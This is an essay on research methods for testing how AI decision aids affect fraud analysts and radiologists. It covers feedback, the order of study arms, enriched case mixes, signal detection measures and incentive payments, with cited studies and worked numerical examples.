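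Ratings of trust are a poor substitute for records of what people do. *The dynamics of trust and reliance in human AI interactions*, a dissertation that combines work on repeated use with interviews, found that trust and reliance change differently over time. Some early experiences anchored people's behaviour and led to temporary overreliance. An experimenter should therefore draw the first cases at random like the rest, because a demonstration in which the aid is always right could influence decisions for some time afterwards.

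A further question is whether people can still reason without an AI after using it for a long time. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reports that the logistics professionals interviewed in *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) came to trust their AI planning system over time, although they recognised its imperfections. The same paper objects that research of this kind examines whether people rely on an AI appropriately but leaves out whether they keep the ability to reason unaided. A study that lasts an afternoon is too short to detect a loss of that ability, but one that runs for several weeks could include a block of unaided cases at the beginning and another at the end.

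### Feedback on mistakes

The fraud analysts said they periodically get feedback at work on their overall performance and individual errors, and described this as a continuing process of learning that the experiment lacked. Amarasinghe and colleagues accepted that analysts might learn to use explanations better over time, so the lack of feedback could have hidden a benefit of the explanations.

Suppose a fraud model gives too much weight to mismatched addresses in December, when many people send gifts. An explanation can show an analyst that a high score rests on the address, but the analyst can learn only from the outcomes that such scores are usually too high. An analyst who wrongly declines several gift orders and later sees them on a list of errors can start to discount the score only in those cases. The fraud analysts also said they would trust explanations more over time if the screen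 showed how accurate the explanations had been for previous transactions.

Feedback might equally leave the comparison unchanged, because analysts who see only the score would also learn from their errors. Analysts who see explanations would do better only if the explanations made that learning faster or more precise. They might also learn that the explanations are useless and stop reading them, which would remove the delay from reading but not improve their decisions.

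The amount and timing of feedback can change how people use an aid. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites experiments by Lu and Yin in which people with little feedback used rules of thumb, and relied on an AI too much in some situations and too little in others. At the other extreme, participants in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) learned after every decision whether they and the AI had been right. This is a sensible way to study how trust changes, but it teaches people about the aid much faster than a weekly list of errors would.

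A study that runs for a few hours a week cannot match both the timing of live feedback and the number of cases it covers. In the invented fraud team, each analyst would review 40 cases an hour with the new model, or 1,400 in a 35-hour week, including 280 frauds. A participant who does one two-hour session a week sees 80 cases and 16 frauds. Weekly feedback would therefore cover less than a seventeenth as many cases as in live work, while waiting until the participant had seen 1,400 cases would take more than four months. Feedback after each session is a reasonable compromise, as long as the researchers report how many errors it covered.

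The content of the feedback should also match what analysts receive in live work. Researchers who use past transactions know every outcome, whereas a merchant learns mainly about the frauds its analysts let through. If participants receive a complete list of the purchases they wrongly declined, they may become more lenient than analysts who seldom hear about such mistakes.

### The order of the arms

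Practice and fatigue also distort comparisons when everyone goes through the arms in the same order, as the fraud analysts did. Among the explanation arms, TreeSHAP came first and the placebos last. Differences between these arms could therefore reflect anything else that changed over the weeks of the experiment.

Excluding the penalty for escalations, analysts' time per case fell by 13% between the data-only arm and the score arm. English mammogram readers also sped up by 13% over the first 20 cases of a session, with no change of screen. The comparison is loose because the readers' speed partly resets after a break, but practice or a quicker rhythm could account for some of the time that the score appeared to save. The escalation rate was significantly higher with TreeSHAP than with random explanations (p = 0.03), but Amarasinghe and colleagues suggested that the order of the arms might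 explain this difference too.

A Latin square varies the order so that each arm comes first, second and third equally often:

| | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | Data only | Score | Score and explanation |
| Analyst B | Score | Score and explanation | Data only |
| Analyst C | Score and explanation | Data only | Score |

Suppose none of the arms has any effect, but practice makes analysts 6 seconds faster in the second block and 9 seconds faster in the third than they were in the first. If everyone followed analyst A's order, the score would appear to save 6 seconds and the explanation another 3. In the Latin square, practice lowers every arm's average by the same 5 seconds, so no arm appears faster than another.

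The square works less well when one arm affects the next, which is known as carry-over. Analysts who reach the explanation arm after the first block always come straight from the score arm. If they have formed a habit of trusting the score, they bring it with them. Six analysts could each follow one of the six possible orders, so each arm would directly follow each of the others equally often. This would balance the carry-over between arms but not remove it.

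Changing the order of the arms cannot undo what analysts have already learned. Analysts B and C reach the data-only arm after seeing which features the model treats as signs of fraud, and they can look for those features themselves. Their unaided decisions may therefore be better than those of analysts who have never used the aid, which would make the aid appear less useful. The 2022 fraud study put the data-only arm first, but even then the arm was not free of such knowledge, because the same analysts had seen explanations of the model's scores in the 2021 experiment.

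Three analysts are also too few for the square to be reliable. If analyst C gains more from practice than the others, part of that gain will look like an effect of the arms C did later. Testing for order effects in a small sample gives little reassurance. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) compared clinicians who used the AI first with others who worked unaided first, and found no significant difference in trust. But the AI-first group had only nine people, and equal trust would not show that order had no effect on accuracy.

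With enough analysts, it is best to assign each person to a single arm. With only three, a good compromise is to start everyone on data alone, give each analyst a different order of aided arms, and end with another block of data alone. If analysts are no faster or more accurate in the last block than in the first, practice and knowledge of the model probably matter little. If they have improved, the aided arms benefited from more than the aid, but researchers can't tell how much of the improvement came from practice and how much from knowledge of the model.

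### A procedure for setting the length

The experimenter should use the live logs to set the length of a session, by measuring how many cases analysts decide between breaks. When choosing a typical figure, the experimenter should weight each session by the number of cases in it. Among radiologists in Norway, 58% of batches contained between 2 and 40 readings, but those batches accounted for only a quarter of all readings. About half of the readings were in batches of more than 72. A study with 30 cases per session would have resembled the typical batch but missed the conditions under which the radiologists made most of their decisions. If live shifts last eight hours and the study can't run that long, some sessions should take place late in a working day.

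Each arm should begin with a practice period that the researchers leave out of the main analysis. Amarasinghe and colleagues proposed a version of this for future work, in which participants would train with each arm and then have a performance review, and only later decisions would count towards the results. Further feedback should follow the schedule used in live work as closely as the number of cases allows, and should be the same in every arm.

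A pilot can show how long the practice period needs to be. The researchers plot time per case and accuracy against the number of cases an analyst has completed in that arm. In this invented pilot, three analysts work with the score alone and with an explanation:

| Cases completed in the arm | Time with score (s) | Time with score and explanation (s) | Extra time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | 52 | 70 | 18 |
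| 41 to 80 | 48 | 58 | 10 |
| 81 to 120 | 47 | 52 | 5 |
| 121 to 160 | 47 | 51 | 4 |

The explanation adds an average of about 9 seconds per case over all 160 cases, but only 4.5 seconds after the first 80. A practice period of 80 cases would therefore be sensible, and would take two hours per arm at the live rate. As with the pace, the researchers should fix the length of the practice period before the main study. They should still report the practice cases separately, because an employer with high staff turnover will often have new analysts who are slower while they learn.

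A second plot, against the number of cases since the last break, helps to separate fatigue from practice. If analysts slow down towards the end of each session and recover after a break, they are probably tired. If they start the next session as fast as they finished the last, they have learned from practice. This requires at least two sessions per arm, with the cases in random order so that difficulty does not steadily rise or fall.

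The accuracy plot will be much noisier than the time plot. Each row of the table covers 120 decisions by three analysts in total, so an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 7 points. Only 24 of those decisions (20%) involve fraud, and if the analysts catch half of the frauds, the margin of error for the share caught is about 20 points. A flat accuracy plot is therefore weak evidence that analysts have stopped learning. If the extra time is still falling when the study ends, the researchers should describe the results as applying to new users and run a longer study to estimate the extra time for experienced ones.

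## Choosing the mix of cases

In live work an analyst may review thousands of cases a month, and so see a number of frauds even when fraud is rare. An experiment with a few hundred cases may contain too few frauds to show whether an AI aid helps analysts catch them. Many experimenters therefore enrich their test sets, which means raising the share of positive cases. The first fraud experiment raised it to 50%, while the second kept the live rate of 15%. Enrichment saves a lot of time, but people who see more positives may become more willing to call a case positive.

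### How many positives a study needs

Each 500-case arm of the 2022 experiment contained about 75 frauds. Analysts with the score caught 49% of them, with a 95% interval of about 11 points either way. At a base rate of 1%, 500 cases would contain five frauds, and the interval would be about 44 points either way, which is too wide to be useful.

Comparing two arms takes even more cases, because both estimates contain chance error. If an aid raises the share of frauds caught from 49% to 59%, each arm needs about 390 frauds to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, even if every decision is independent.

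| Base rate in the study | Cases per arm | Hours per arm at 40 cases an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39,000 | 975 |
| 5% | 7,800 | 195 |
| 15% | 2,600 | 65 |
| 50% | 780 | 20 |

Enrichment makes the estimate of the share of frauds caught more precise, but it can make the estimate of overall accuracy less precise. If half of the 500 cases are frauds, the margin of error for the share caught falls from 11 points to 6. If analysts wrongly decline 12% of legitimate purchases, the margin for overall accuracy at the live fraud rate of 15% rises slightly, from 3.1 points to 3.5. It rises because accuracy at that rate depends mostly on legitimate purchases, and the enriched set has fewer of them. Adding frauds makes sense when missed frauds are the main concern.

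The rate to match also depends on what counts as a positive. According to *How one block of trials influences the next*, cancer might be present on 0.5% of breast-screening images, but 5% to 10% of cases might look suspicious enough to need more tests. A set with the right share of cancers would still feel different from live work if it left out harmless findings that resemble cancer.

### The same mammograms in live work and in a laboratory

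Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, had radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in both settings. Fifty showed cancer, and 50 came from women who had no sign of it for at least two more years. Some of the cancer cases were earlier scans that had been passed as normal, although a radiologist could see the tumour in hindsight.

The researchers gave each of the 100 test cases a fictitious name, identification number and date of birth, keeping the true birth year, and added it to the screening queue of an urban hospital. Fourteen radiologists there had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were tests. Each test case went to one radiologist, who was told it was a test only when trying to file a final abnormal report. Nobody reported recognising a test case. The researchers spread the cases over nine months, so that the share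 of cancers in the queue rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%.

Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. Half of the cases in this session showed cancer. The radiologists had missed 30% of the cancers in live work but missed 12% in the laboratory (p < 0.005). In the laboratory, every reader found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in live work, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was 20% in live work and 27% in the laboratory, but this difference was not significant.

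Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the setting changed along with the share of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. The researchers doubt that motivation explains the result, since people should try harder for real patients. That is a fair point about effort, but radiologists also have less reason not to report a doubtful shadow when they know that no healthy woman will be called back for tests. Lower stakes could therefore produce fewer misses and more false alarms even if prevalence stayed the same.

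A cleaner experiment would be hard to run, because radiologists would notice at once if even 10% of live screening images showed cancer, and a laboratory session with 1% cancers would need thousands of normal images. The combined difference still shows that professionals can look much better at finding rare cases in an enriched laboratory session than they are at work. It does not show whether a lower share of positives would have removed the gap.

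### Separating skill from willingness to report

An analyst can miss fewer cancers by getting better at telling them from healthy tissue, or by reporting more images as suspicious. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It assumes that each case produces some strength of evidence in the analyst's mind, and that the analyst reports any case whose evidence is above a chosen level. Positive cases produce stronger evidence on average, but the bell-shaped distributions for positive and negative cases overlap.

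Sensitivity, or d-prime, is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Zero means that the reader cannot tell positives from negatives at all. The decision criterion, *c*, is the reader's cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the averages. A positive value means that the reader needs more evidence than the midpoint before reporting a case, and a negative value means less. If H is the share of positives reported and F is the share of negatives reported:

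d-prime = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The pooled rates from Evans and colleagues give:

| | Live work | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers reported (H) | 70% | 88% |
| Healthy images reported (F) | 20% | 27% |
| z(H) | 0.52 | 1.18 |
| z(F) | −0.84 | −0.61 |
| d-prime | 1.4 | 1.8 |
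| Criterion | 0.16 | −0.28 |

Both the criterion and d-prime changed, but the evidence for a change in criterion is stronger. If we treat all the readings as independent, a rough 95% interval for the change in criterion is 0.1 to 0.7 towards reporting more cases. The interval for the change in d-prime is −0.2 to 1.0, which includes zero. Readers with a constant d-prime of 1.6 and the two criteria in the table would miss 26% of cancers live and 14% in the laboratory, with false-alarm rates of 17% and 30%. These figures are close enough to the observed ones that chance could explain the remaining differences.

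### Why a laboratory experiment found no effect

Gur and others published an experiment in 2003 that seems to contradict this. According to *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2007), 14 readers interpreted images at five levels of prevalence, and the researchers detected no effect on the area under the ROC curve. This curve plots the share of positive cases reported as positive against the share of negative cases reported as positive, as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen negative one.

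The area depends only on how the reader ranks the cases, so it stays the same if the reader becomes more suspicious of all of them equally. The number of missed cancers can still fall a good deal, because the reader reports more of the cases. Both results can therefore be right, and Evans and colleagues note that a later reanalysis of Gur's data found a change in confidence ratings consistent with a shift in criterion.

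An experimenter who reports only the area under the ROC curve will not see this shift. Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015) also object that the area ignores both prevalence and the different costs of misses and false alarms. An employer needs to know about both, so experimenters should separately report the share of positives caught and the share of negatives wrongly reported as positive.

Much of the evidence for a shift in criterion comes from visual-search experiments. In one by Wolfe and others, people searching for a tool among overlapping objects missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. In a later experiment by Wolfe's group, newly trained airport screeners also missed rare targets.

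Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Sensitivity did not change reliably. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly in either respect. Smaller studies tended to find larger increases in the evidence needed, which may point to publication bias, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. The average is probably an overestimate, but people do appear to need more evidence when targets are rare.

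The shift grew with the gap between the two rates, by about 0.05 standard deviations per percentage point. A move from 15% to 50% should therefore cause a smaller shift than one from 2% to 50%. This estimate is rough for fraud review, because most of the experiments used low rates between 2% and 5%.

Of these tasks, checking identity documents is the closest to fraud review. In *You shall not pass*, participants caught a smaller share of the faces that did not match the photograph when mismatches were rarer. Their criterion for reporting a mismatch became stricter, while their ability to tell matches from mismatches changed much less.

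### How people learn what to expect

Keeping the share of positives secret does not prevent a shift in how readily participants report one, because they form their own estimate of the share as they work. Feedback helps them form it faster. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. When positives are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, people who received feedback became much more reluctant to report a cancerous blood cell when such cells were rare.

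The effect can reverse when people get no feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories and one category became rarer. Without feedback, participants began to include milder examples in that category. Fraud review partly involves judging what counts as suspicious, so analysts who rarely see fraud might start to decline odd but honest purchases. An experimenter cannot safely assume which way judgments will shift in a job where nobody has measured it.

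Practice cases also create expectations. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that most attempts to stop people missing rare targets in baggage X-rays failed. A burst of practice with many targets and full feedback seemed to help when it came before a block with rare targets and no feedback. Such practice may be useful for training screeners, but it is a risk in an experiment. If the practice set includes many frauds to show analysts what the aid does, the extra suspicion may carry over into the main cases.

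The information attached to a case can have a similar influence. In *Increasing prevalence expectation in thoracic radiology leads to overcall*, Littlefair, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2016) asked 33 radiologists to search for nodules in 47 chest X-rays, ten of which contained them. Each radiologist read the set twice, each time with a different one of three accounts of the patients: previous cancer, no history, or a visa application. Radiologists reported nodules in more of the healthy images when they believed the patients had had cancer than when they believed they were applying for visas (p = 0.02). No other comparison was significant.

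Stating a rate may have less influence. In *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues (2016) showed 13 trainee radiologists the same ten videos of the colon three times, telling them that 20%, 50% or 80% of cases in the source population were abnormal. Five of the ten videos actually showed a polyp. The trainees found 71% of the polyps when told 20%, 86% when told 50% and 75% when told 80%. The difference between 20% and 50% was significant, but detection did not keep rising at 80%, and two difficult videos probably accounted for most of the variation. With only five polyps, the experiment cannot rule out a modest effect.

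For fraud review, these results suggest showing participants why each case entered the queue, along with the transaction. A note that a rule flagged the card as recently stolen makes analysts more suspicious than the transaction alone would.

### How the mix changes the value of an aid

A shift in criterion is mainly a problem when it affects some arms more than others, which can happen because an aid can have different effects on a suspicious analyst and a cautious one. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 24 lay participants in each experiment. They searched real mammograms with tumours pasted in. In some experiments, a red box imitated a computer aid. It marked 60% of the tumours correctly, marked the wrong place for 20% and did not appear for the other 20%.

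When participants looked for one particular tumour at a prevalence of 2%, they missed 5.6% of the tumours that the aid correctly marked with a box and 25.8% of those it left unmarked. At a prevalence of 50%, they missed 0.1% and 1.7% respectively. Participants in a separate experiment without any aid missed only 10.2% at the 2% prevalence, so part of the larger gap there arose because people with the aid neglected the tumours it failed to mark. The gap therefore overstates how much correct boxes help when cancer is rare.

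The table combines all the tumours, marked or not, to show the overall effect of the aid. In the harder task, participants looked for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign.

| Task | Cancers missed, targets common (%) | Cancers missed, targets rare (%) | False alarms, common (%) | False alarms, rare (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tumour, no aid | 0.7 | 10.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| One tumour, with aid | 0.9 | 11.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
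| Eight masses, no aid | 8.5 | 20.0 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Eight masses, with aid | 8.9 | 9.9 | 32.0 | 35.9 |

Targets were present in 50% of images when common, and in 2% (one tumour) or 4% (eight masses) when rare. In the harder task, the aid halved the share of cancers missed when targets were rare and made no difference when they were common. An experimenter who tested only the set with common targets would have concluded that the aid did not help anyone find cancer. The aid also roughly tripled false alarms, so some of the gain came from participants reporting cancer in more images. The comparison is between different groups of students and other volunteers with little training, and is not an estimate of the effect on radiologists.

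Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used 758 Swedish mammograms, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. They also had the decision made on each mammogram in live screening. Radiologists in the study, who did not know the share of cancers, read the set without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. Two radiologists read each image and discussed any that either had flagged.

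| | Cancers caught | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original live screening | 61% | 2% |
| Enriched study without AI | 81% | 33% |
| Enriched study with AI | 75% | 14% |

The researchers suggest that the study radiologists gradually realised how many cancers there were and lowered their threshold for flagging a case. The AI then drew them back towards its own threshold, which the researchers had set to match ordinary screening. On its own, the AI flagged 4% of the healthy women and 69% of the cancers, compared with the 61% of cancers that the original radiologists caught. An aid that reduced detection in the study might therefore increase it in live screening.

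The study readers were also different people from the original readers, and they lacked earlier images and the patients' histories. These differences could matter as much as prevalence. The study readers' d-prime without AI was 1.3, compared with 2.4 in live screening. A shift in criterion alone could not produce that gap.

Enrichment also changes what people learn about the aid. Half the women in the study had cancer, and about 95% of this AI's flags were correct. If 0.5% of women had cancer, only about 8% of its flags would be correct. Participants in the enriched study therefore had good reason to trust the AI's flags, even though most would be wrong in screening. They also had reason to distrust its all-clears, because a quarter of them were wrong in the study, although almost none would be wrong in screening.

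Researchers still test AI aids on enriched sets. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), from Singapore, reports detection rates, false alarms and accuracy that together imply about 50% of the cases were cancers. With AI, the share of cancers detected rose by 4.7 percentage points among junior trainees and 8.7 among senior trainees, while the 2-point gain among consultants was not statistically significant. All three groups wrongly reported cancer in only 3% to 5% of healthy images, with or without AI. Enrichment evidently does not always make readers as ready to report cancer as those in Sweden were, so there is no standard correction for its effect.

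### What reweighting corrects

Reweighting the 2021 fraud results to 15% fraud meant assuming that the analysts' detection and false alarm rates would stay the same. The invented fraud team, which expects 20% fraud with its new model, illustrates what happens if those rates change. Suppose its analysts catch 80% of frauds and wrongly decline 26% of legitimate purchases in a study with 50% fraud, but decline purchases less readily in live work, where they catch 64% of frauds and wrongly decline 12% of legitimate purchases. Their d-prime is about 1.5 in both settings.

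| Per 1,000 cases | Frauds missed | Legitimate purchases declined | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study, 50% fraud | 100 | 130 | 77.0% |
| Study reweighted to 20% | 40 | 208 | 75.2% |
| Live work, 20% fraud | 72 | 96 | 83.2% |

Reweighting corrects the numbers of frauds and legitimate purchases, but the analysts' decisions still reflect how suspicious they were in the study. After reweighting, the estimated number of blocked customers is more than twice the live figure, and the estimated accuracy is further from the true value than before.

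The same problem affects estimates of an aid's benefit. Reweighting the Swedish results to a cancer prevalence of 0.5% makes the AI appear to prevent 186 needless recalls per 1,000 women. But the original radiologists recalled only about 16 healthy women per 1,000, so the AI could have prevented at most about 16.

An experimenter can sometimes correct for the criterion as well. False alarms are easy to measure at the live rate, because almost every case is a negative. At a 1% base rate, 500 cases give a false alarm rate to within about 3 points. The experimenter can then combine this rate with the d-prime from the enriched set:

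z(live detection rate) = d-prime in study + z(live false alarm rate)

For the fraud team, this gives 62%, close to the true 64%, but it works only if sensitivity is the same in both settings. Applied to the laboratory results from Evans and colleagues, it predicts that radiologists would catch 83% of cancers in live work, but they caught 70%. For the Swedish study, it predicts 21%, but the actual figure was 61%. The correction is therefore best used to test how much the conclusion depends on the criterion, and is a poor substitute for measuring live detection.

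### Choosing a base rate

When positives make up 15% or 20% of live cases, the experimenter should normally keep the live rate and have analysts review more cases. At 20%, the 390 frauds in the earlier calculation require 1,950 cases, or about 49 hours per arm. That is a lot of time for three analysts, but the experimenter doesn't have to guess how enrichment changed their behaviour. Using the same cases in every arm, with different analysts seeing each case with and without the aid, removes chance differences in difficulty between arms without adding frauds.

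With a base rate near 1%, moderate enrichment is a reasonable compromise. Raising the rate to 10% cuts the hours per arm from 975 to about 98. The experimenter can tell participants that the mix may differ from work without disclosing the exact rate, but should expect them to notice eventually. A moderate rate does not guarantee normal behaviour. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 15% of the readings were of cancers, and 28 radiologists gave false alarms on 36% of the healthy images. Individual false-alarm rates ranged from 15% to 66%, so the choice of readers may matter more than a difference of a few percentage points in prevalence.

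A set with 50% positives and reweighted results is the cheapest option, and it suits early comparisons of whether an aid helps people tell positives from negatives. It is a weak basis for forecasting missed frauds or blocked customers. If the budget rules out the other designs, the experimenter should add a block of cases at the live rate to measure false alarms, and report results at more than one plausible decision criterion.

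Whatever the fraud rate in the experiment, the added frauds should be a random sample of live ones, because reweighting by base rate cannot correct for a set of unusually crude frauds. Frauds may also take longer to review than legitimate purchases. If they do, the experimenter has to slow the arrival of cases so that analysts are busy for the same share of their time as in live work.

Researchers can avoid an artificial setting by adding positives to the live queue, but the number added has to be small. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulation in which researchers inserted fake positives to make cancer seem more common. Participants found more of the targets, but false alarms rose almost threefold, to about 20%, and participants became no better at telling targets from non-targets. In a live queue, those extra false alarms would affect real patients or customers.

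## Stakes, incentives and instructions

Even if a study copies the pace and case mix of live work exactly, an analyst who declines an honest purchase does not turn away a customer, and a radiologist who flags a healthy woman's scan does not call her back for tests. Participants do not face the consequences of their errors or have to explain them to a manager, and they have less reason to save effort for other cases.

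### Why the direction is hard to predict

Analysts worry about both missed cases and false alarms, and these worries affect their decisions in opposite ways. In breast screening, fear of missing a cancer leads radiologists to recall more women, while concern about needless tests leads them to recall fewer. Both worries weaken in a study, and the effect on decisions depends on which was stronger at work. A fraud analyst who declines doubtful purchases mainly for fear of fraud losses may approve more of them in a study, while one who approves them mainly to avoid insulting good customers may approve fewer.

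Analysts who will not have to defend a mistake to a manager may overrule the score more freely and escalate less often. However, the researchers also see the analysts' decisions, and they know the right answers. Analysts who suspect that their employer will see the results may feel more exposed than on an ordinary shift.

A model in Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), *When Thinking Pays Off*, relates effort and stakes to the use of an AI aid. A person can accept the AI's answer or work out their own. If they care only about the outcome and the effort, they will accept the AI's answer when:

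chance the AI is right ≥ chance the person is right − (cost of effort ÷ stakes)

The stakes are the reward for a correct decision plus the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose an analyst working alone is right 85% of the time and would give up 1 unit of reward to avoid that work. If the stakes are 20 units, the analyst should accept any AI answer that is at least 80% likely to be right. If the stakes fall to 5 in a study, the threshold drops to 65%, and the analyst should follow the aid much more often. But analysts may also mind the effort less in a study, because no other cases are waiting. If the analyst would give up only 0.1 units to avoid the work, and the stakes are still 5, the threshold rises to 83%, and the analyst should rely on the aid less than at work. Designers therefore can't predict from lower stakes alone whether analysts will rely on the aid more or less than at work.

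### Radiologists who could recall as many women as they liked

In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* (2019), Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues asked five experienced breast radiologists to examine 200 mammograms, 20 of which showed cancer. In the first session, when the radiologists could recall as many cases as they thought necessary, they recalled between 18.5% and 34.0% (median 25%). The Australian standard for a woman's first screening is a recall rate of 10%.

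The researchers offered three explanations. The radiologists knew that no patient would be recalled. They may have expected a laboratory set to contain more cancers than usual. They also lacked the medical histories and earlier images they normally have, so they may have recalled doubtful cases as a precaution.

Part of the gap arises because cancers made up 10% of the test set. The median radiologist caught 80% of them, so correct recalls account for 8 points of the 25% recall rate. In ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, they would account for less than one point. Comparing recalls of healthy women is fairer. The median radiologist recalled 19% of them, and individual rates ranged from 12% to 28%. A radiologist who met the 10% standard in live screening would recall about 9% or 10% of healthy women, so the excess is about 9 points instead of 15.

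This remaining excess could come from the lack of consequences, from a criterion that shifted because the radiologists expected more cancers, or from the missing images. All three conditions were present throughout, so the study cannot separate their effects. The 10% figure is also a national standard that, according to the researchers, is often not strictly enforced, and the five radiologists may have recalled more than that at work.

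A follow-up could narrow the possible explanations by giving half the readers the earlier images and histories, using a set with fewer cancers, and comparing each reader's recall rate for healthy women with their own rate in live work. Any remaining excess would be a rough estimate of the effect of having no real consequences, though it would also reflect anything else that still differed. Similarly, the Swedish radiologists' higher recall rate in the enriched study cannot be attributed entirely to the absence of real patients.

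### What payment changes

Researchers often use payment to make up for the lack of real consequences. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much people earned for performing well. The most common result was no change in average performance, although higher pay often made results less variable, probably because fewer people answered carelessly. Introducing some performance pay changed behaviour more often than raising an existing payment.

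Pay helped most in tasks where trying harder improves the result. In an experiment by Libby and Lipe, people studied 28 controls that an accountant might look for in an audit. Those who earned 10 cents per correct item, with a bonus for the top five, later recalled 12.0 of the controls, compared with 9.8 for people on a flat fee. When both groups only had to recognise the controls on a list, the figures were 16.3 and 15.8. By analogy, a bonus might lead a fraud analyst to read a long card history to the end, but it cannot teach them about an unfamiliar kind of fraud.

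Extra effort can also make people less accurate. Arkes and others asked people to predict which students had won honours, and gave them a formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants generally used it and got 66% right, while those paid 10 cents a prediction tended to abandon it and got 63% right. A bonus for accuracy might likewise lead analysts to second-guess a good fraud score, and a study would then understate how useful the score is.

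Payment also makes people less inclined to present themselves well. In one experiment, 31% of participants said they would buy a product, but only 9% bought it when they had to pay. An analyst may similarly examine every explanation to look thorough, and a bonus combined with a realistic workload could weaken that tendency.

Professionals may need a bonus less than students do. Camerer and Hogarth report that, in a few experiments, one session of practice had about as much effect as at least tripling the pay. Their review is informal, and they counted results instead of pooling them, so effects that small studies missed would count as no effect.

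More recently, *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI help. Of these, 52 mentioned a bonus, usually for performance and most often for accuracy, but researchers seldom explained how they had chosen the amount. Eight did not mention incentives. In 36 studies, researchers stated a purpose for the incentives, usually to make the experiment more realistic. Only 12 studies discussed how the incentives might have affected the results, and only 5 discussed how researchers had explained the incentives to participants. The review excluded studies that relied only on employees or students, so it offers little guidance on paying professional analysts.

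Adding a bonus to make an experiment more realistic can change the measured benefit of an AI aid, even if average accuracy stays the same. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for correct ratings did not raise raters' overall accuracy, whether or not they had AI assistance. It seemed to help them with harder items, however, and it reduced the measured benefit of the assistance.

The behaviour researchers reward may matter more than how much they pay. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify distorted images with AI advice, under three schemes with the same maximum payout of £1.80. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus a 3 pence bonus if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. The third group's bonus was 6 pence but applied only to images on which the AI had low confidence. This targeted bonus reduced overreliance on the AI and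 improved results. When the bonus applied to every image, participants pursued it at the expense of performance.

Incentive schemes such as a higher bonus for being right when the AI is wrong may suit an employer who wants to change how analysts use an aid, but they are risky in a study that measures how analysts use it. Kaur and colleagues consider this bonus in a worked example and decide against it because the study's purpose was to measure reliance. An experiment on a fraud score should pay analysts for the results of their decisions, whether or not they agreed with the score.

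### Turning live error costs into a bonus

With the weights that Amarasinghe and colleagues used for dollar regret, a missed fraud costs 3.75 times as much as a wrongly blocked sale of equal value (3 ÷ 0.8). A designer can build a bonus that weights the two errors in the same ratio.

Suppose a session for the invented fraud team has 80 purchases of 100 dollars each, 16 of them fraudulent. Every analyst receives normal hourly pay plus a bonus that starts at 12 dollars and cannot fall below zero. Each missed fraud reduces the bonus by 75 cents, and each blocked legitimate sale reduces it by 20 cents. These deductions are one four-hundredth of the merchant's losses, which are 300 dollars for a missed fraud and 80 dollars for a blocked sale. An analyst who approved every purchase, or declined every purchase, would lose the whole bonus.

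If the chance that a purchase is fraudulent is *p*, approving it costs the analyst 75 × *p* cents on average, and declining it costs 20 × (1 − *p*) cents. These costs are equal when *p* is 20 ÷ 95, or about 21%, so the analyst should decline any purchase riskier than that. If the bonus instead paid 20 cents for every correct decision, the analyst should decline only purchases that were more likely fraudulent than not.

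Suppose a purchase has a 30% chance of being fraudulent. Under the cost-based bonus, approving it loses an average of 22.5 cents and declining it loses 14, so the analyst should decline. Under the accuracy bonus, approving it earns an average of 14 cents and declining it earns 6, so the analyst should approve it on the same evidence.

The table shows how this affects decisions on 1,000 purchases, 200 of them fraudulent. It assumes the analyst has a d-prime of 1.5 and chooses the best criterion for each bonus.

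| | Bonus for accuracy | Bonus based on live costs |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds missed | 114 | 48 |
| Legitimate purchases blocked | 38 | 171 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 78% |
| Merchant's loss | $37,200 | $28,100 |

The accuracy bonus produces more correct decisions but costs the merchant about a third more. Analysts do not calculate probabilities, and their established habits would probably keep them from fully adopting either criterion. But paying for accuracy in a study still pushes them towards missing more fraud, which could make an aid that prevents missed frauds look more useful than it would be at work.

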